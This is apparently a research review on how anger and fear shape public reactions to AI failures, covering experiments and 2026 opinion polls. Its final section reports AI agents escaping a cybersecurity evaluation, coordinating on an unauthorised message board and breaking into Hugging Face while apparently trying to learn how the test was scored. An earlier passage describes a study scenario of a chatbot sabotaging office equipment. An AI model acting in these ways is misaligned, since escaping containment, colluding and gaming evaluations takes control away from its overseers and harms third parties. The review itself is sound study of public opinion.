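Angrier people took fewer precautions, but this link disappeared once Sleboda and colleagues controlled for risk perceptions and trust. Angrier people also saw more danger, which would normally lead them to take more precautions, so distrust probably explains why they took fewer. If the same holds for AI, officials facing an angry public would be wrong to assume that people who ignore official advice think AI is safe.

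### From anger to policy

The best recent evidence on policy preferences comes from the economists Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025). *Emotions and Policy Views* reports their experiment on climate change, run with a national sample of Americans in November and December 2024. The paper gives the final sample as 6,366 people in its text and 5,390 in its tables. Participants were randomly assigned to watch a video meant to provoke anger, one meant to provoke fear, one of relaxing scenery, or no video. Each video had two parts of about a minute each.

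The anger and fear videos were both about wildfires in California. The fear video showed a woman trapped in her car by a forest fire, then a conversation between firefighters and a woman trapped in her burning home. It blamed nobody. The anger video explained that Pacific Gas and Electric, a large utility, had failed to maintain its ageing equipment and started a fire that led to 84 homicide charges. It then described the company's small fine and accused the state regulator of withholding evidence.

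The researchers grouped the answers into four indices and compared each change with the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Donald Trump voters.

| Index | Effect of the anger video, as a share of the Harris–Trump gap | Effect of the fear video |
|---|---|---|
| General attitudes to climate change | 22% | None detected |
| Support for climate policies | 12% | None detected |
| Support for policies that help poorer or harder-hit groups | 16% | None detected |
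| Willingness to act personally | 24% | None detected |

These are large effects for a two-minute video. People in the anger group were more supportive of the Paris Agreement, a carbon tax and a ban on combustion-engine cars, and more willing to eat less meat and fly less. None of the indices measured how likely or severe people thought climate disasters were, so the experiment doesn't show whether anger raised or lowered risk judgments.

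The experiment also can't separate the effect of anger from the effect of information about blame. The anger video told viewers that a company had been negligent and that the authorities had let it off lightly. Someone could learn this without getting angry and still reasonably conclude that the existing rules were too weak. To isolate the effect of anger, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same facts in a neutral form, and none of the four groups did.

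Some of the results do seem to come from emotion. For example, a utility's neglect of its power lines is no reason to eat less meat. But the fear video also made people angrier, and it had no detectable effect on their views. Either it provoked too little anger to matter, or the story about blame accounted for much of the anger video's effect.

This is a serious flaw for psychologists who want to know what anger does by itself. It matters less for predicting the reaction to an AI incident, because news reports that make people angry usually do so by identifying who was at fault. Naming a culprit seems likely to move policy views more than describing the horror of the event, whether the shift comes from the anger or from the information about fault.

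The comparison groups may also differ because the researchers dropped people who did not watch a whole video, could not play it or could not say what it had been about. These exclusions removed about 2,600 people but could not affect the group that watched nothing, so the people left in the video groups may have been more patient or more interested. The researchers report that differences in drop-out rates were small. In any case, the exclusions cannot easily explain why the anger video worked and the fear video did not, since both groups faced such checks.

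An earlier experiment by the same team, run just before the 2024 election with more than 3,500 Americans, suggests that anger can spread to other political issues. After watching the videos about the utility, one group became more supportive of trade barriers, immigration restrictions and redistribution from rich to poor. These positions do not all belong to one party, so the anger did not simply push people to the left or the right.

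Besides showing videos, the researchers introduced each topic with a leading question. The one on trade mentioned China and asked what made people "really angry and revolted". The main results combine the effects of the videos and the questions, so by the time people gave their views on tariffs, much of their anger may have been about trade rather than carried over from the wildfire.

### Anger on social media

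The team also used a language model to help classify the emotions in millions of posts on X, formerly Twitter. In July 2025 they reported that anger in posts about climate change had doubled between 2013 and 2023, while fear had hardly changed. To check whether angrier people had joined the platform, Algan and colleagues matched 15,493 users to voter registration records, followed them over time, and found that the same people had become angrier. In the wider sample of users, this accounted for about 80% of the rise, and changes in who was posting accounted for the rest.

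The size of the increase is unsettled. In December 2025, the team put it at 80% for the same voters. *The Rise of Anger* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the share of voters' policy-related sentences expressing anger rose by 35% between 2013 and 2025. The team also found that angry posts receive around 60% more retweets than unemotional ones. Politicians' anger rises when their party loses power and falls when it returns to power, but citizens' anger rose sharply from 2016 and has not come back down.

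The team did not look for posts about AI, but their findings suggest two problems with using posts to measure the reaction to an AI incident. A rise in angry posts over several years could reflect the general trend rather than a reaction to AI, and the most widely shared posts will make the public look angrier than it is. An analyst would need to compare posts about AI with posts about other subjects over the same period.

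### Revised predictions for AI

The evidence since 2001 supports the following changes to the predictions. They remain extrapolations from other subjects.

| After an AI incident | Original prediction | Revised prediction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened people's estimates of AI risk | Higher | Higher, by a modest amount | Fairly strong |
| Angry people's estimates of AI risk | Lower | Higher than calm people's, though perhaps still lower than frightened people's | Preliminary, but from two different kinds of study |
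| Angry people's estimates of unrelated risks | Lower | Possibly lower | Mixed: Ferrer and Ellis support it, while the replication found the reverse for bad events |
| Policies that frightened people favour | Precaution | Unclear | Weak: fear had no detectable effect on climate policy |
| Policies that angry people favour | Punishment | Government action more broadly, including regulation | One main experiment, which mixed anger with blame |

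In the case of the insurer's chatbot, on the newer evidence, the reader angered by the pharmacist's emails and the reader frightened by the inexplicable fault would probably both rate the danger from medical chatbots higher than a calm person would. The angry reader might want compulsory testing as well as prosecutions. Judging by the pandemic, the two would differ more over whether to trust a regulator's assurance that the chatbot was now safe, which the frightened reader would be more likely to accept and the angry reader more likely to doubt.

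## How do people react to AI failures in experiments?

In most experiments on AI failures, everyone reads about the same harm, but some people read that an algorithm caused it and others that a person did. Researchers then usually ask about outrage, blame or trust. Their results suggest that people get less angry at an algorithm than at a person who does the same thing, but are quicker to conclude that other algorithms will fail too. Few researchers have measured fear after a specific failure. Experiments on fear mostly use articles about what AI might do in the future.

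### Outrage at an algorithm

A program Amazon developed to rate job applicants marked down CVs containing terms such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) built eight studies with more than 3,900 participants around cases like this one.

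In the main test, 770 Americans read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that the cause was a human resources specialist who gave women lower ratings than men, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm that did the same. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the discrimination made them angry, outraged and disgusted. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

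Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit. It is 0.42 standard deviations, about the size of fear's average effect on risk judgments. In five further studies, which also covered discrimination by race and age, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest figure is probably the better guide to the general public, because it came from the largest and most representative sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom. People were still angry at the algorithm, since a score of 61 is on the angry side of the scale.

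Bigman and colleagues propose that this is because people do not think algorithms are prejudiced. Participants rated whether the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them. The specialist scored 75 and the algorithm 59. When the researchers controlled for this difference, no gap in outrage remained.

To test the explanation more directly, Bigman and colleagues varied who had written the algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, almost the same as for a human culprit (5.85), and 4.96 when they worked for a company founded and managed by women. This fits the explanation, but they acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at the sexist company.

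In a third test, some participants read that the algorithm formed its own tastes, much as a human would, and others read that it was a mathematical tool. The humanlike description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (60 against 46), but outrage was about 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people are also more willing to forgive a machine that seems human, and that this offset the outrage at its apparent prejudice. If so, it is hard to predict how people will react when a chatbot that talks like a person causes harm.

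Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the deficit. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger deficit, and those who said they knew least showed none.

All of these experiments concern discrimination, where motive matters a lot. People may suspect that a manager who rates women lower dislikes women, but few would suspect that a nurse who misreads a chart wants to hurt the patient. If perceived prejudice drives the deficit, the deficit should be smaller for ordinary mistakes. It should not apply to voice-cloning fraud, because the fraudster is a person with an obvious bad motive.

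### Outrage at the company

People may be less angry at an algorithm but still angry at the company that used it. Bigman and colleagues tested this by measuring participants' outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Algorithm screened applicants | Person screened applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
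| After learning of it | 65 | 60 |

Outrage rose less for the company with the algorithm, by 41 points compared with 49 for the other company. But it started at a higher level, because some people disliked the use of an algorithm to screen applicants. By the end, the difference in outrage between the companies was not statistically significant, and the one with the algorithm had, if anything, provoked slightly more. In another study, participants who judged two discriminating companies side by side were somewhat more lenient towards the one that had used an algorithm (54 against 60 on a scale of blame, punishment and anger). So a company can't count on an algorithm to protect it from public anger.

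The algorithm did clearly affect legal judgments. In the last of the eight studies, 225 men read that women were suing the company for intentional discrimination. The men's average support for holding the company liable was 67 out of 100 when a person had rated the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had.

This result applies to a narrow case. Participants learned that the lawsuit required proof of "intentional prejudice", so those who thought an algorithm had no prejudice were applying the rule correctly. The study does not show how people would judge a company sued for carelessness, which is the more likely accusation when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The study also left out women, the group the company had discriminated against.

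Bigman and colleagues also asked the Norwegian technology workers what the company should do. The workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but they were about as worried and about as likely to want an apology, an internal audit and more hiring of women. The sample is too small to rule out modest differences, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who are less angry about an AI failure will demand less in response.

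### From one failing system to others

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied what people conclude about other AI systems after one fails. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about errors in government services.

One of the studies used a real case from Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state brought in an algorithm to recalculate the hours, and it cut hers to 32 without explanation. The researchers gave 205 Americans a news article about the case. Half read the true version, and the rest read that a person had made the calculation. All the participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) employed by Kentucky would get disability benefits wrong.

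Although nobody had read anything about Kentucky, those who had read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32, compared with 4.84 among those who had read about the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. In the real case an algorithm caused the failure, so the researchers did not recruit people from Arkansas or Kentucky, who might have recognised the story.

Longoni and colleagues call this tendency algorithmic transference. It appeared in other government programmes and among people with technical training, as the table shows.

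| Error that participants read about | Likelihood that another algorithm would err (1 to 7) | Likelihood that another person would err (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments (300 people, nationally representative) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of fraud (202 technology specialists) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits (403 people), with no information about how much algorithms differ | 5.28 | 4.39 |
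| The same error, after reading that the algorithms (or people) differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The last two rows come from a test of Longoni and colleagues' explanation, which is that people see algorithms as much alike and other people as varied, so they generalize more from one faulty algorithm than from one careless official. When participants read that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap almost disappeared. This was a heavy-handed test because the text nearly gave participants the answer, but it does show that people will revise the inference when they have a reason to.

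Human supervision also lowered expectations of error. In a separate experiment, participants who had read about one state's faulty algorithm rated the likelihood of errors in a second state at 5.39 if that state's algorithm made the final decision, and at 4.30 if it only assisted a human decision-maker. The 4.30 rating was no higher than the rating for a person working alone.

In the main comparisons, everyone who rated another state's algorithm had first read about a failure, so some of the difference could be distrust of algorithms that participants already felt. Longoni and colleagues reply that such distrust should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ, and it mostly did not. That is a fair answer, but a group that had read about no failure would have settled the question.

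Whether transference is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies either build their own algorithms or buy them from various contractors, so an error by one agency's algorithm is weak evidence about another's. The inference is more reasonable for chatbots, because different companies often build their products on the same model. If a shared model gave the dangerous advice about medicines, customers of other insurers that use it would be right to worry.

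Transference also reduced people's willingness to use services. Parents and pregnant women who read about an algorithm's errors in family benefits rated their likelihood of applying for those benefits about one point lower on the seven-point scale than those who read about a person's errors. The effect on trust was larger. After reading that an algorithm for preventing child abuse had failed in one police department, people rated their trust in a different department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on a person.

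How journalists describe a failure may also affect how people react to it. In another experiment, some participants read that an algorithm had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and others read that a company had. Those who read about the algorithm expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than those who read about the company expected another company to (4.21). A headline about "AI" may therefore damage confidence in the whole technology, while one about the company would mainly damage confidence in that company.

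### Less anger and wider distrust

If both findings hold for AI incidents in general, people will tend to be less angry at an AI system that causes harm than at a person who causes the same harm. In the terms of the appraisal-tendency framework, this is because an algorithm is a poor target for blame. But people will also tend to doubt other AI systems more, so their risk estimates should rise for many AI products at once. Together, these reactions would favour general rules for AI over punishing one offender.

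This remains a prediction, because the two findings come from separate experiments. Bigman and colleagues did not ask whether other companies' algorithms would discriminate, and Longoni and colleagues did not measure anger. People may also be just as outraged at the company, as the before-and-after experiment showed. In the case of the insurer's chatbot, the pharmacist's emails would probably remove much of the outrage deficit, since they identify human culprits with a bad motive, but they would not necessarily stop people from doubting other medical chatbots.

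In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind, were to behave morally or immorally.

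The sabotage made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general, but it made them think worse of human assistants by a similar amount. The asymmetry that Longoni and colleagues had found appeared only in the second experiment, with 684 people, in which the assistant had a name and participants rated "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". In that experiment, sabotage by one AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but sabotage by one person did not make them think worse of humans in general.

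That is perhaps because people have met many decent humans. The result suggests that the size of the asymmetry depends on how broad a group people have in mind. After an incident with a medical chatbot, doubt might spread to other medical chatbots much as doubt about one surgeon spreads to others at the same hospital. The difference between machines and people would be largest in attitudes to AI as a whole.

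The sabotage scenario is also the closest of these experiments to an AI agent acting against its operators' wishes. The assistant in the story acts on purpose, unlike most of the algorithms in the other experiments. Participants judged the individual chatbot more harshly than the individual person in the first experiment, but they judged the named AI less harshly than the named person in the second. Manoli and colleagues did not measure fear or anger, so we can't tell from their work whether an agent that seems to have intentions is more frightening, more infuriating or both.

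### Self-driving cars

Studies of crashes conflict on whether people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. Participants blamed the self-driving car more, and the difference was larger when the victim died. But Longoni and colleagues cite work by Awad and by Gill in which people found it more acceptable for an automated vehicle than for a human driver to harm a pedestrian.

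The findings may conflict partly because studies ask different questions. Someone can think that a machine caused a death without thinking that it did anything wrong. Blame also depends on who else could be blamed. Manoli and colleagues summarise a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a risky decision by a person, an AI system or a corporation. When harm followed, participants blamed the AI less than the person or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human to hold responsible when something goes badly wrong. Other researchers found that people blame service robots less than the firms that deploy them, partly because robots seem to have less control over events.

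By the same logic, a driverless car crash should provoke less anger than a drunk-driving crash, unless people find someone to blame, most likely the manufacturer. A company that hid a known fault should provoke as much anger as any careless driver. None of these experiments tested whether people then became more afraid of other self-driving cars.

### Stories and headlines about AI risk

Researchers have come closer to measuring fear by varying what people read about AI's dangers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia rated their concern about AI before and after reading a story. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than statistics did. Participants found the stories about a victim more vivid, which accounted for the difference.

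An incident with a named victim may therefore raise more concern than a report of thousands of anonymous victims, even though the report is better evidence of a widespread risk. Tammy Dobbs's lost hours of care, for example, are easier to picture than an error rate. But the experiment measured only concern, so it can't distinguish fear from anger.

Some critics worry that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about present problems. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that stories about existential risk do not distract from immediate harms.

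### Fearful and hopeful articles

The most direct test of fear about AI comes from a University of Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) A control group read no article about AI risk. The other three groups each read an article saying that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

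The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low. Participants' self-reported fear accounted for much of the effect, as the theory predicts. The fearful article would have had more effect if people had not also found it less credible.

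All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modeled on the one that approves medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope increases support more than fear does. People who felt more fear supported regulation more. The hopeful article provoked less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading people that regulation would work.

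Fear had a clearer advantage in building support for a proposal to pause some AI development for six months. The fearful article increased support the most, and feelings of hope reduced it. This suggests that frightened people favour a pause, while support for a regulator also depends on whether people think regulators are capable. The result is also the best AI-specific evidence for a link between fear and precaution, which did not appear in the American experiment on climate change.

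Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and urges caution about all of these findings. The study used only one article for each emotional tone. The hopeful article included ways to reduce the risk, which the fearful one left out, so people may have responded to that information rather than to the tone. None of the articles described a real incident.

A larger experiment in May 2024 used more everyday material. Some of its 3,165 American participants read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version explained how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. The other described harms in the same areas, such as errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

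On seven-point scales, the article about harms worsened people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article about benefits improved them (0.40). The article about harms also increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article about benefits had no significant effect on this. Readers of the article about harms agreed more strongly (by 0.31 points) that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications, and had slightly less trust in science to solve problems without creating new ones.

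People's views of AI therefore moved much further than their views of regulation. Many may have already favoured regulation, leaving less room for an increase. The experiment did not measure emotions, so the change could reflect fear, anger or just new arguments. It also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the groups may differ in attentiveness, as in the climate experiment.

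### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who had come to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

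Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from the band centred on 50% to the band centred on 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because the bands were broad and a small movement can push the median into the next one.

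Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If the same pattern held for AI incidents, news of one would shift the views of people who had rarely thought about AI and have little effect on those of specialists.

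There are good reasons not to read much more into the survey. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half already put the risk at about 50% or more. Among AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also a co-author of the study. About half the audience of 180 did not complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

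People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Although fear is supposed to go with uncertainty, they may still have been frightened, since a person can be quite sure that the future is dangerous and unpredictable. But the survey did not ask about emotions, and arguments alone could have changed people's minds.

### Warnings that move people to act

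Campaigners disagree about whether to frighten people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking about extinction will not build a public movement for AI safety, and that talking about concrete harms would mobilise people better. The FrameWorks Institute, in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

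The experiments support some of this advice. Vivid stories about individuals increase concern more than statistics do, and people support regulation more if they think it can work. But the Oxford experiment does not support the idea that frightening messages about catastrophe are useless. Those messages increased support for a pause more than the hopeful message did, and both kinds made people say they were more willing to find out more and talk about the risks. What people say in a survey is weak evidence of what they will do afterwards, so neither side yet knows which message builds a movement.

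### The missing experiment on anger

No experiment appears to have made people angry about AI and then measured their estimates of AI risk or the policies they favour. Bigman and colleagues measured anger as a response to the story but did not test whether it affected later judgments. The experiments with articles about AI compared fear with hope, or harms with benefits, and none included an article designed to make people angry.

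An experiment on medical errors may indicate how people would react to AI failures. Its 245 participants read messages designed to provoke either anger or fear. The anger messages made people more hostile to the health workers responsible and more supportive of punishment, as the theory predicts, while the fear messages did not have the expected effects. A medical chatbot's error is a similar kind of harm, but it is less clear whom people would want to punish for it.

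This would not be difficult to test for AI. All participants could read about the insurer's chatbot, including the pharmacist's warnings. Some could then write about what made them angry, some about what frightened them, and some about a neutral detail such as the order of events. Because they would all have the same facts, it would be easier to attribute differences in their answers to emotion than in the climate experiment. The results would also show whether anger about an AI system makes it seem more dangerous, as the research on integral anger suggests, or less dangerous.

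## What did the public feel and want after the AI incidents of 2026?

The best evidence on how people react to a real AI incident comes from opinion polls. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. In October, three times as many Americans named AI among their top priorities for the president and Congress as in the previous December. Large majorities wanted stricter rules for AI, as they had before July. The polls can't show that the break-in changed public opinion, and they reveal little about anger because pollsters seldom asked about it.

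### The break-in and the warnings

The agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, a controlled test of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

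This incident had no obvious person to blame, such as a fraudster or a careless pharmacist. The direct victim was a company, not the kind of identifiable person who raises concern in experiments.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Alarm grew after his resignation (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei also warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Researchers said the leading companies were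 racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

By the time pollsters asked most of their questions, Americans had heard about a break-in, a resignation and a plea for caution from the companies. Executives normally reassure the public after an accident, but these executives said the danger was growing.

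### The polls in order

Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that most people thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, reported that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. In March a majority told Quinnipiac University that AI would do them more harm than good, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). YouGov (2026) found strong support for more regulation in early April, and another YouGov poll (2026) found in May that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77% of registered voters in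 a Fox News poll that month said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

Younger people's feelings had also changed. In a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, reported in Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), the share who agreed that artificial intelligence made them angry had risen from a year earlier, but the share who said it made them anxious was about the same.

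After the break-in, a CNN poll summarised in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) asked people how they felt about AI. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll on the pace of development by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its question about harm. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked how many people named AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on.

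The following table puts the main results in date order. Where it gives a publication date, the interviews took place earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Poll | People questioned | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 Americans | Whether government has done too little, too much or enough to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| 24 February–4 March | Gallup | 1,572 Americans aged 14–29 | Whether AI makes them angry or anxious | 31% angry (22% in 2025), 42% anxious (41% in 2025) |
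| Published 30 March | Quinnipiac, via Bloomberg | US adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their daily lives | 55% more harm |
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens | Whether there should be more or less regulation | 75% more |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | Americans | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| **July** | | | **Break-in at Hugging Face** | |
| 17–20 September | Reuters and Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | AI's impact on society | 39% negative (36% in August) |
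| Published 24 September | CNN and SSRS, via The Yeshiva World | Americans | Whether AI's growth makes them more fearful and concerned or more hopeful and excited | About 75% more fearful and concerned |
| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Same question as in March | 53% more harm |
| Published 8 October | Associated Press and NORC | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
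| Early October | Navigator Research | Americans | Top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% chose AI (7% in December 2025, 11% in August, 16% in September) |

### Which changes are bigger than chance

A different sample of people would have given slightly different answers, so small changes between polls may mean nothing. Reuters and Ipsos gave their September poll a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Roughly speaking, 19 such polls out of 20 would land within 3 points of the result they would get by asking every adult. When two polls are compared, both contain error, so the margin for the change is larger than the margin for either poll:

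margin of the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Reuters reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The latest poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's poll did too, the margin of error for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Opinion may well have worsened a little, but a 3-point rise is weak evidence of it. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed to question about 2,000 people in each poll to distinguish a rise of that size from chance.

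Only 11% in the same poll said AI's impact was positive. The remaining half were unsure or did not answer, and a later incident could still shape their views.

The rise in anger that Gallup found among young people is larger than the margin of error. IT-Online reported that 31% were angry in 2026, up from 22% in 2025. Gallup's margin for 2026 was 3.6 points. Even if the 2025 survey had the same margin, the margin for the change would be about 5.1 points, well below the 9-point rise. The real margin was probably smaller, because Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* reports that nearly 3,500 people took part in 2025. They were aged 13 to 28, so the two surveys covered the same generation a year apart.

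Anxiety about AI among young Americans hardly changed, from 41% in Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) to 42% a year later. Both surveys came before the July 2026 break-in, so it can't explain why young Americans became angrier. Gallup suggests that worries about work and learning may explain their growing scepticism. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workplace outweighed the benefits, up from 37%.

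The share of people who made AI a priority rose from 7% to 21%, which is far too large an increase to be chance. Even if Navigator Research had questioned only 200 people each time, the margin of error for the change would be about 7 points, half the size of the rise. With 1,000 people each time, the separate increases from August to September and from September to October would probably be real too. By October, about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but far more, 61%, chose inflation and the cost of living.

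People's opinions of AI itself changed much less. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, which the pollster calls "little changed". That share had risen by 11 points in the year before March. In May, 71% told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, and in October 64% told the Associated Press and NORC the same. The pollsters use different methods, so these figures do not show a fall, but they give no sign of a rise.

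More people seem to have come to regard AI as an urgent political issue without changing their minds much about how harmful it was.

### People or machines

Agents carried out the break-in without instructions to attack, but when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing harm. CBS News found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own. The two results are compatible because people can worry about both, and Quinnipiac asked them to pick one.

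Nor does it show that the break-in had no effect, since there is only one reading and the 33% might have been 20% in June. But it does suggest that an incident involving rogue agents will not automatically make rogue agents the public's main fear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings were largely about loss of control, while the most common worry was misuse, where there is a human to blame.

Even so, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac opened its release by linking the findings to recent warnings about rogue agents. YouGov presented its British poll, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, as a response to a series of warnings that week.

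### Why the polls cannot isolate the break-in

Public concern about AI was already growing before the incidents, so even if it kept rising afterwards, the incidents may have added nothing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May, before the break-in, found that most younger and most older people expected job losses.

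Jobs remained a major worry in the autumn. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, roughly eight in ten people said the government should give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. In the CNN poll, 48% said AI was hurting their personal finances and 18% said it was helping them. These economic worries have no obvious connection to a break-in at a company that most people had probably never heard of.

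At the same time, companies were building data centres, the large computer facilities that run AI systems, and many local residents objected. Nearly nine in ten people told CNN they were concerned about this construction. The United States was also approaching elections on 3 November, and nearly two-thirds of registered voters said AI and data centres would be an extremely or very important factor in their vote for Congress. A voter who wanted Congress to focus on AI might have had a local data centre in mind. The rise that Navigator measured was steepest from August to October, in the middle of the campaign.

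Warnings from AI companies may also have changed public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If people changed their minds because Amodei and Altman told them to worry, they were responding to an argument from people they considered well informed, or to alarm from people with inside knowledge, rather than reacting emotionally to the break-in. But the break-in may have helped prompt the warnings, and so affected the public through them. A single poll in September cannot separate these possibilities.

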